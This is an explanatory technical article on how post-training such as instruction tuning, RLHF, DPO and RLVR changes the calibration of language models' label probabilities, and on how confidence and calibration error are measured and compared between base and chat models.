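# How Instruction Tuning and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Affect the Calibration and Classification Behaviour of Language Models

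## How does a chat model assign a label, and what do instruction tuning and RLHF train it to do?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into a chat model that answers users in a dialogue. The best-known parts of post-training are instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of answers that human raters prefer.

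Many people now use chat models for zero-shot classification, in which they give the model a text and a list of labels and accept the label it returns, without training it for the particular task. The computation that produces the label also produces a probability, which can serve as the model's confidence in that label. Calibration is the agreement between this confidence and how often the labels are right. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models tend to be calibrated and that chat models tend to lose this calibration. To understand why training on human preferences would affect a label's probability, it helps to know how the model computes that probability.

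### From next-token probabilities to a label

Suppose a moderator asks a model whether a post is "hateful" or "not hateful". The model processes the instruction and the post and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. In ordinary chat, software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A classifier can instead compare the probabilities of the allowed labels.

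This is easiest when each label has a one-token name. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the letters U and S for "unsafe" and "safe" and applies the softmax to those two logits alone. With H and N for the moderator's two labels, the same rule reads:

$$\hat p(\text{hateful}) = \frac{e^{\ell_H}}{e^{\ell_H}+e^{\ell_N}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_H-\ell_N)}}$$

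The confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 5 gives 99%. Training that widens the gap therefore raises the confidence without changing any labels. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot text classification, extends the method to any number of labels. It assigns each label a one-character option, runs the network once, and picks the option with the highest probability.

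The general quantity is the normalised label probability, which is the probability of one label divided by the sum over all allowed labels:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal Y}p(y'\mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt and 𝒴 is the set of allowed labels. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) use this ratio for classification in *Know When You're Wrong*, and Xiao and colleagues use it for the answer letters A to D.

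When labels are written out in words, a label such as "not hateful" takes at least two tokens, and its probability is the product of its token probabilities. If the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.60 as the first token and "not" 0.38, and then gives "hateful" 0.97 after "not", the probability of "not hateful" is 0.38 × 0.97, or about 0.37. The normalised probability of "hateful" is then 62%. Some practitioners average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them, so that long labels are not penalised for their length. In this example, averaging gives "not hateful" a score of about 0.607, compared with 0.60 for "hateful", so the predicted label changes to "not hateful". *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), a study of biomedical text classification, treats the summed version as the model's actual distribution over the label strings and the averaged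 version as a heuristic that does not represent that distribution.

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, also try arranging the labels in a tree whose branches are tokens. At each fork, they normalise the probabilities over the tokens that lead to an allowed label, then multiply the results along the path. The sentiment labels "very positive" and "very negative" share a first token and differ at the second. The moderator's labels differ at the first token, so the calculation is just 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.38), which gives 61%. Chat models often open with a preamble such as "This post is", so their first token doesn't indicate a label. Restricting the output to the tree also avoids this problem.

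Normalising hides how little probability the model gave to the labels themselves. If the model puts 0.04 on "hateful", 0.01 on "not hateful" and nearly everything else on words like "offensive", "abusive" and "rude", the normalised probability of "hateful" is still 80%. *The Silent Vote* (2026) argues that discarding the probability of such synonyms systematically overstates confidence in the remaining labels. The direction of the error seems less certain, because "abusive" lends some support to "hateful", and counting it could raise the confidence. In either case, a confidence based on only 5% of the model's probability is suspect, which is a good reason to record the unnormalised figures too.

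### The chat template

Software normally wraps the moderator's question in a chat template before a chat model receives it. The template is a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and which role it belongs to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, describes three traditional roles: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. The labelling rules might go in the system message and the post in the user message. The template then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the probability of a label is the probability the model assigns to the label's tokens right after that marker. Every stage of post-training uses this format.

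A base model has learned no such roles. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Researchers therefore present the task as a document that stops where the answer should go. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) prints the question and its lettered options, ends the prompt with the word "Answer:" and reads the probabilities of the next token. A comparison of a chat model with its base model can thus change both the weights and the prompt, so a study has to rule out the effect of the prompt before attributing a difference to the weights.

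### Calibration and overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the labels it gives with confidence c, a fraction c are correct. As a formula, with ŷ for the label the model gives and y for the true one:

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence}=c)=c$$

A model is overconfident at confidence level c if the labels it assigns with that confidence have a probability of being correct that is lower than c. For example, it is overconfident at 90% if only 75% of the posts it labels with 90% confidence have the right label. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single post labelled "hateful" at 70% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

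It is also separate from accuracy. Xiao and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that puts 25% on each of four options whatever the question. It is right a quarter of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated and useless. The two properties can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example of two models that each label the same 100 posts:

| Model | Confidence on every post | Correct labels | Confidence minus accuracy |
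|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70 | 0 points |
| B | 95% | 80 | 15 points |

Model B classifies more accurately, but its confidence is a less reliable indicator of whether its labels are correct. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put it first.

A label can only be judged correct against a reference, which for hate speech is usually a label from human annotators, who disagree with one another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes between uncertainty caused by ambiguous input, which training cannot remove, and uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. Cook and Song expect ambiguity to be the main source of uncertainty in classification. If three in ten annotators would call a type of post harmless, the right confidence for "hateful" is 70%, and a model that reports 99% has lost information that a moderator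 could use.

Losing calibration matters in practice when a team uses the model's confidence to decide which labels a person should check. Suppose the team has 10,000 posts and sends every label with confidence below 90% to a human reviewer. The other 8,000 labels have an average confidence of 95%. If the model is calibrated, about 400 of these unreviewed labels are wrong, and the team can decide whether that is acceptable. If only 80% of them are correct, 1,600 are wrong, and the team has no warning. Overconfidence also reduces the number of posts sent for review, because it raises doubtful ones above the threshold. The team could set a stricter threshold if wrong labels still had lower confidence than correct ones, but that is a different property from calibration and must be measured separately.

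### What each stage of training rewards

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a number called the loss, or equivalently to raise an objective. Pretraining uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, summed over the text:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The symbol π with subscript θ stands for the model with its current weights. Suppose the training text contains many near-identical posts and goes on to call 70% of them hateful. If the model gives "hateful" a probability p and the alternative 1 − p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This loss is 0.93 at p = 0.95 and falls to its minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.70, where the model's probability matches the frequency in the data. More generally, Xie and colleagues state that minimising cross-entropy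 also minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the data and the model. They add that this favours calibration when the data represent the task. That condition matters here because people on the internet use the word "hateful" differently from a moderator's rulebook.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same loss as pretraining, but the text now consists of instructions with good answers, set in the chat template. Developers compute the loss only on the answer. A training example might hold a post and the answer "hateful". The model is still trained to match frequencies, but now those of the example answers. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 examples, mainly written by humans, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mainly written by other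 models. Tülu 3 therefore trains a model mainly to match what another chat model would have answered.

RLHF begins with a reward model, a separate network that developers fit to human comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each answer a single score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

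$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the rater chose. It falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The reward model scores finished text, so the answer "hateful" gets the same score whether the chat model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%.

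Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model against those scores. It generates answers, the reward model grades them, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. The objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned one:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

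The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less freely it can change to increase reward. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), one purpose of the penalty is to keep the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The classic algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each sampled answer it estimates an advantage A, meaning how much better the answer did than expected, and it tracks the ratio ρ between the answer's new probability and its probability when sampled. The quantity it maximises is

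$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Suppose the model sampled "hateful" with a probability of 0.60, the answer did better than expected, and ε is 0.2. Training on that answer stops pushing its probability up at about 0.72, and the next batch starts from the updated probability. Clipping therefore limits how much the model changes with each batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves overall from the model it started as.

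Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective with neither a reward model nor sampling. Lambert sets out the derivation. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the starting model's probability for each answer is multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for r and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z(x), because both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the chat model's own probabilities. Write g(y) for an answer's gain, meaning how far its log-probability has risen above its level in the starting model. With y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, the loss is:

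$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c)-g(y_r)\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

DPO trains the model to increase the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. For any single pair, the loss keeps falling as this relative increase grows. The loss does not depend on the absolute level of either probability, and Lambert notes that both can fall in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling further.

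Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and code, but it would also work for posts with known labels. In the earlier example of posts that are hateful 70% of the time, a model that answers "hateful" with probability p earns an average reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which equals 0.3 + 0.4p and is highest at p = 1. Cross-entropy on the same posts is lowest at p = 0.70. A KL penalty would hold p below 1, but Lambert reports that many RLVR runs drop it, since a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model.

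RLVR often comes late in training, and *Tulu 3* (2024) applies it to a model already trained with DPO. Several 2026 models end with a further step, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Their developers first train specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra by Lambert's count, and then train one student to match the specialists' next-token probabilities on text the student generates. The student should therefore learn the specialists' confidence as well as their skills, whether or not that confidence is justified. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish their full training recipes, so a difference between a finished chat model and its base model may come from any of these stages, only some of which are RLHF.

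## How are a chat model's confidence and its errors measured?

To measure calibration, researchers need to know how confident the model is in each label and whether the label is right. Confidence is harder to determine because different ways of measuring it can give very different results. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tried four methods on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.057 when they used the probabilities of the answer letters, and 0.027 when they asked the model whether each answer was true. The error was 0.17 for stated percentages and 0.27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". The model's weights were the same throughout, so readers need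 to know how confidence was measured to interpret a calibration figure.

### Confidence readouts

For multiple-choice questions, the usual measure of confidence is the option-letter probability, which is the normalised label probability with "A", "B" and so on as the labels. Computing it requires access to token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports that OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, while Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 offered no such function. Most work on token probabilities therefore uses models with downloadable weights. Developers publish little about calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

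Even with full access, a space before the answer letter can change the measured calibration error. Many tokenisers have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two on 15 models. On MMLU, the base version of Gemma 3 4B has a calibration error of 7.4 percentage points with the bare letter and 1.7 with the spaced one, while the chat version has 20.3 and 20.4. Post-training therefore appears to add about 13 points of error when measured with the bare letter and almost 19 with the spaced one.

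Confidence can be measured as the probability of the full label text instead of an option letter, but the probability is then split among wordings with the same meaning. For this reason, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, would not expect calibrated answers unless the prompt lists the options. Fixed class names remove some of the ambiguity, but Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, note that a model may still write "The review is negative" where the class name is just "negative". They still score each class name in the answer position.

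Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True). The model first produces an answer, then a second prompt shows it the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is true. The confidence is the probability of the token "True". This turns any answer into a two-way classification, so it also works for open-ended questions. But the score also depends on how the second prompt is written. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, and that it helped to show the model several of its samples before it judged one of them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was 16 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's message than when the same answer was in the user's. Xie and colleagues use "Yes" and "No" and normalise over the two. They set a token's probability to zero if it is not among the 20 most likely, so the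 confidence becomes 100% when "Yes" is on the list and "No" just misses it.

A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or choose a phrase, which requires no access to the model's probabilities. If the model chooses a phrase, the researcher must then assign it a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1, which puts "somewhat high" at 0.67. They chose this spacing themselves, and a different one would give a different calibration error. A stated percentage is generated text, so the model can assign probability to more than one number. If it gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "70" a probability of 0.4, recording only the likelier number leaves out the 70.

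The remaining readout is the share of repeated samples that agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many replies to the same question and have a second language model reduce each one to a short answer. The most common answer is the prediction, and its share of the samples is the confidence. If 14 out of 20 replies to the moderator's prompt amount to "hateful", the confidence is 70%. With B(z) for the short answer that reply z reduces to, the share estimates the total probability of every reply with meaning k:

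$$\pi(k\mid x)=\sum_{z:\,B(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

This method solves the problem of competing wordings but adds sampling noise. With 20 samples and a true share of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. The method also separates high probabilities poorly, and many chat models give probabilities in that range. A model that gives "hateful" a probability of 99.5% will produce 20 "hateful" replies out of 20 about nine times in ten, and a model that gives it 95% will do so about a third of the time.

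*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, adds that sampled answers reflect both the model's own distribution and the settings of the software that draws the tokens. In its experiments, cutting off the least likely tokens, as is usual, had only a small effect. The probability of a valid answer varied far more, from 0.21 to nearly 1 across the instruction-tuned conditions kept for analysis.

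### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The label probabilities at the start of a reply can mislead when a chat model opens with a preamble or declines the question. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested how much this matters in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. For each question, they recorded the option with the highest first-token probability. They also had the model write a full reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option given in the reply.

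On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two methods disagreed for Llama 2 7B Chat as much as 66% of the time. On MMLU the results were:

| Chat model | First token and written answer disagree | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

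Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement on the survey questions for five of the six models, but did not remove it. Giving an example of the format often increased the disagreement. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

Refusals caused many of the remaining mismatches. In its written answers, Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, yet the first-token method still returned a letter for each one. Posts sent for moderation could easily provoke refusals too. Researchers studying hate speech will miss these refusals if they look only at the label tokens, and if they read the text, they have to decide whether to count refusals as errors.

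*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, finds that written answers are also more robust to changes in the prompt, and strongly cautions against relying on first-token probabilities alone. That advice seems right for identifying which label the model chose. But a written label doesn't come with a confidence, so researchers who want token probabilities have to find a position in the output where those probabilities correspond to the choice of label.

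Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two ways in which a model's likeliest first token can fail to show its answer. In misalignment, the token is not a valid option. In misinterpretation, it is valid but means something else, such as the article "A" in a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". To reduce both problems, they start the model's reply for it with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". This prefix raised the share of MMLU questions on which the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a valid letter as its likeliest first token from 9.5% to 99.3%. The model's accuracy, with the choice restricted to the valid letters, rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, and its calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.13. The prefix doesn't always work; with it, Phi-4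 still produced a valid letter on only 41% of the questions.

Llama scored 63.1% even though it was about to write something other than a letter on nine questions out of ten. The small probabilities left on the letters still pointed to the right answer most of the time. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can't be relied on. Its prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including the instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right, with five numbers to choose from. Qwen3 models started by answering the quoted question, so on Qwen3-4B the five numbers together had a median probability of about 3 in a quadrillion. Normalising over them still produced a plausible-looking forecast, but across three Qwen3 models it was no better than chance at predicting when a reader would be right. Starting the reply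 with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the numbers' median probability above 0.999 for all three models, and the forecasts then did somewhat better than chance.

Guo and colleagues found a related fault in lm-polygraph, a software library that computes P(True). The library measured the probability of "True" at a point where Qwen3 models were about to write an option letter, and this probability was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers on MMLU. Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" made it informative, even though that combined probability was close to zero. A low total probability for the permitted answers is therefore a reason for suspicion, but only checking the normalised scores against the correct answers can show whether they are still useful.

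A high token probability doesn't necessarily show confidence in an answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995. When the experimenters made it start maths solutions with less likely tokens, it solved nearly as many problems, so the high probability reflected a preference for a particular wording.

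### From confidences to a calibration score

Once every label has a confidence and a verdict, the simplest summary is a reliability diagram. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and plot the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points below it are overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each of the M bins weighted by its share of the N predictions:

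$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model labels 100 posts. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.65 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

If the model instead gives every post a confidence of 0.74, which is its overall accuracy (74 right out of 100), all the posts fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But the moderator can no longer use confidence to decide which labels to check. Nearly constant confidence occurs in practice. When Guo and colleagues took Qwen3-14B's forecasts from its written text, the forecast was 70 for 232 of 240 passages.

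Separating right labels from wrong ones is the job of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac12P(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The moderator's team needs to know how good this separation is before setting a stricter threshold for review. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure overconfidence that leaves the order unchanged. On the trivia questions that Xie and colleagues used, Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.41, so its confidence was useful for ranking answers but far from its actual accuracy.

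The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. The 100 posts show how the three measures differ. The last row keeps the model's two groups but corrects the first group's confidence to 0.80:

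| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.201 |
| 0.74 for every post | 0 | 0.50 | 0.192 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.187 |

The constant and the corrected confidences have the same ECE, and the correction leaves AUROC unchanged. The corrected confidences have the best Brier score of the three. The constant comes second, because the original model's overconfidence hurts its Brier score more than its modest separation of right from wrong answers helps. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the forecasts also did slightly worse than a constant, even after the repair. Their average Brier score across the Qwen3 models was 0.254, compared with 0.250 for always answering 50%.

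ECE and the Brier score can therefore rank methods differently. Estienne and colleagues point to a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues in which new confidence methods had the best ECE on a trivia dataset while the original probabilities had the best Brier score. Estienne and colleagues would choose the original probabilities, because the new methods lowered ECE but were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This argument is strong when someone has to act on the confidences. But the Brier score alone is a poor guide to the narrower question of whether post-training makes models overconfident, because a chat model that classifies more accurately can improve its score while becoming more overconfident.

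None of these scores shows why a model is right. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, trained older language models such as BERT to classify texts. On news topics BERT had an ECE of only 0.01, yet by their measure 97% of its predictions relied on words that merely tend to occur with a topic. Such a model could become poorly calibrated when the news changes.

### Bins, smoothing and the labels not chosen

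ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. For example, a model might label 50 posts with a confidence of 0.91 and get all of them right, then label another 50 with a confidence of 0.99 and get 45 right. It is underconfident by 9 points on the first group and overconfident by 9 points on the second. If both groups fall in a single bin from 0.9 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. If narrower bins separate the two groups, the ECE is 0.09.

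Narrow bins hold few predictions, so chance alone can produce a large gap between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten posts in a bin at 70%, the gap will average about 11 points, and ECE counts gaps in either direction as error. Bins of equal width make this worse for confident models, because most of their predictions fall in the top one or two bins and the rest are nearly empty. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) recommends bins with equal numbers of predictions, which gave more consistent rankings of calibration methods as the number of bins changed.

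Published ECE figures are hard to compare, partly because studies choose different bins and count different answers. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and count only the top answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count all four options. They report an ECE of 0.118 on MMLU for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B without its chat template, while *Mind the Gap* reports about 0.04 for the same model at almost the same accuracy. The two studies also word their prompts differently, so bins and options may account for only part of the difference. Comparing a chat model with its base model within one study is much safer than comparing numbers across studies.

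SmoothECE, devised by Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces the bins with a moving average. Each prediction contributes its residual, y − c, to nearby confidence levels through a bell-shaped kernel K of width σ, and the score adds up the absolute size of the smoothed residuals:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\Big|\,dt$$

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that a search finds the width σ that equals the resulting score, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it. Nakkiran and colleagues use this measure in their study of sampled answers. The measure removes the arbitrary bin edges, but it still gives a score near zero to a model that always states its overall accuracy. Like ECE, it therefore needs to be used with a measure of separation.

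A different problem is that ECE usually looks only at the label the model chose. Suppose a model labels 50 posts "hateful" and 50 "not hateful", always with a confidence of 0.8. Of the first group 30 are right, and of the second all 50 are. Overall 80% are right, so the ECE is zero, although the model is far too sure of "hateful" and not sure enough of "not hateful". Classwise calibration error catches this by checking each label's probability separately, including when the model did not choose that label. In the version that Nixon and colleagues call static calibration error (SCE), with K labels and B bins, it is:

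$$\text{SCE}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b,k)-\text{conf}(b,k)\big|$$

Here n is the number of texts whose probability for label k falls in bin b, conf is their average probability for that label, and acc is the share of them that have it. In the example, 60% of the posts given a probability of 0.8 for "hateful" are hateful, and none of those given 0.2 are. The gap between conf and acc is 0.2 in both bins, so the SCE is also 0.2. Label-bias scores measure this tendency to favour one label more directly.

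The effect can be large on real data. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier with a common method and measured an ECE of 0.007, while the classwise version was three times as high. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that a widely used implementation of SCE does not match the definition in Nixon and colleagues' paper, so the abbreviation alone does not show which formula was used.

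### Oh and Hwang's comparison of measures

*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) showed early on that these choices can determine whether post-training appears to harm calibration. It compared seven base models with their aligned versions: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B and Qwen2 72B. The tasks were multiple-choice tests of science, medicine, common sense and general knowledge, with no examples in the prompt.

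Oh and Hwang measured confidence in three ways. The "choice" method used the logit of the option letter. "Continuation-sum" added up the scores of all the tokens in the answer's text, much like the full-label readout. "Continuation-min" used only the lowest-scoring token in the answer. They introduced continuation-min because the options in a question are often nearly identical, as when four masses in kilograms differ only in the exponent, and the lowest-scoring token is likely to be where the options differ.

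After alignment, ECE fell for OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. This contradicted earlier reports that alignment damages calibration. But when Oh and Hwang computed SCE for the same pairs of model and task, it rose or hardly changed.

The change in SCE also depended on the readout. SCE rose consistently with continuation-sum, and with option letters it rose for every model on every task. With continuation-min, it fell in four cases. For Llama 3 8B, it fell by 1.3% on HellaSwag and 2.7% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. For Mistral 7B, it fell by 6.1% and 6.3% on the same two tasks.

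Oh and Hwang conclude that alignment consistently harms calibration when it is analysed under stricter conditions. The exceptions look weak. The four falls in SCE are small and appear only with continuation-min, which uses the score of one token, not the probability of the answer. The falls in ECE could reflect better calibration for the top answer alone, while the probabilities of the other options get worse. But the option-letter method has the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found that same year, and Oh and Hwang did not report how often the aligned models would have written a letter next. Part of the increase in calibration error that they measured with letters could come from cases where the models would have written something else. Error also rose consistently with continuation-sum, which does not use letters, and this suggests that such cases do not explain the whole increase.

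The order of the models was also stable across tasks. With option letters, OLMo 7B had the largest percentage increase in SCE on every task and Qwen2 72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this to differences in the data and algorithms used for alignment. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because a base model with a very small error will show a large percentage increase even if the absolute change is modest. Model size could also matter, since the least affected model was the largest, although Llama 3 70B ranked only between fourth and sixth of the seven.

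## How much worse calibrated are chat models than their base models?

Percentage increases like Oh and Hwang's don't show how large the calibration error becomes. The best-known figures from before and after post-training come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023), which plots GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU. The plots include the probabilities of all four option letters, not just the chosen one. The base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074.

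That is a tenfold increase, although 0.074 may not sound like much. It looks small partly because it is an average over all four options. Suppose a model gives its chosen letter a confidence c, splits the remaining probability evenly, and is right with frequency a. The probability of the chosen letter is off by |c − a| and that of each other letter by a third as much, so the average error is half the gap for the chosen answer:

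$$\tfrac14|c-a|+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13|c-a|=\tfrac12|c-a|$$

By this calculation, 0.074 corresponds to a gap of about 15 percentage points between GPT-4's confidence in the answers it chose and their accuracy. The conversion is rough because real confidence varies from question to question.

OpenAI didn't specify in the plot's caption which MMLU questions it used, how many there were, or whether both versions received the same prompt. GPT-4's base model isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Post-training made GPT-4 overconfident, but its effect on accuracy varied by test. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from professional and academic exams, while the post-trained version did much better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from tempting falsehoods.

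### Six open models on the same questions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a fuller comparison on MMLU, using a smaller and a larger open-weight model from each of three families. They tested each model in three ways. First, they gave the base version a plain prompt that ended in "Answer:". Second, they gave the chat version the same prompt, so any difference came from the weights. Third, they gave the chat version the question in its chat template, with "Answer:" already placed at the start of its reply. The last column of the table compares the base version's accuracy with that of the chat version in its template.

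| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat with plain prompt | ECE, chat with template | Accuracy, base to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% to 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% to 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% to 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% to 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% to 58.1% |
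| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% to 74.5% |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 68.1% to 72.9% |

On average, post-training added 13.1 points of calibration error and the template another 2.7. Most of the added error therefore comes from the change in weights, and a user can't avoid it by leaving out the template. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the template added almost as much error (4.9 points) as the change in weights (5.1). Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template. The Brier score still got worse for all six models, even though higher accuracy tends to improve it.

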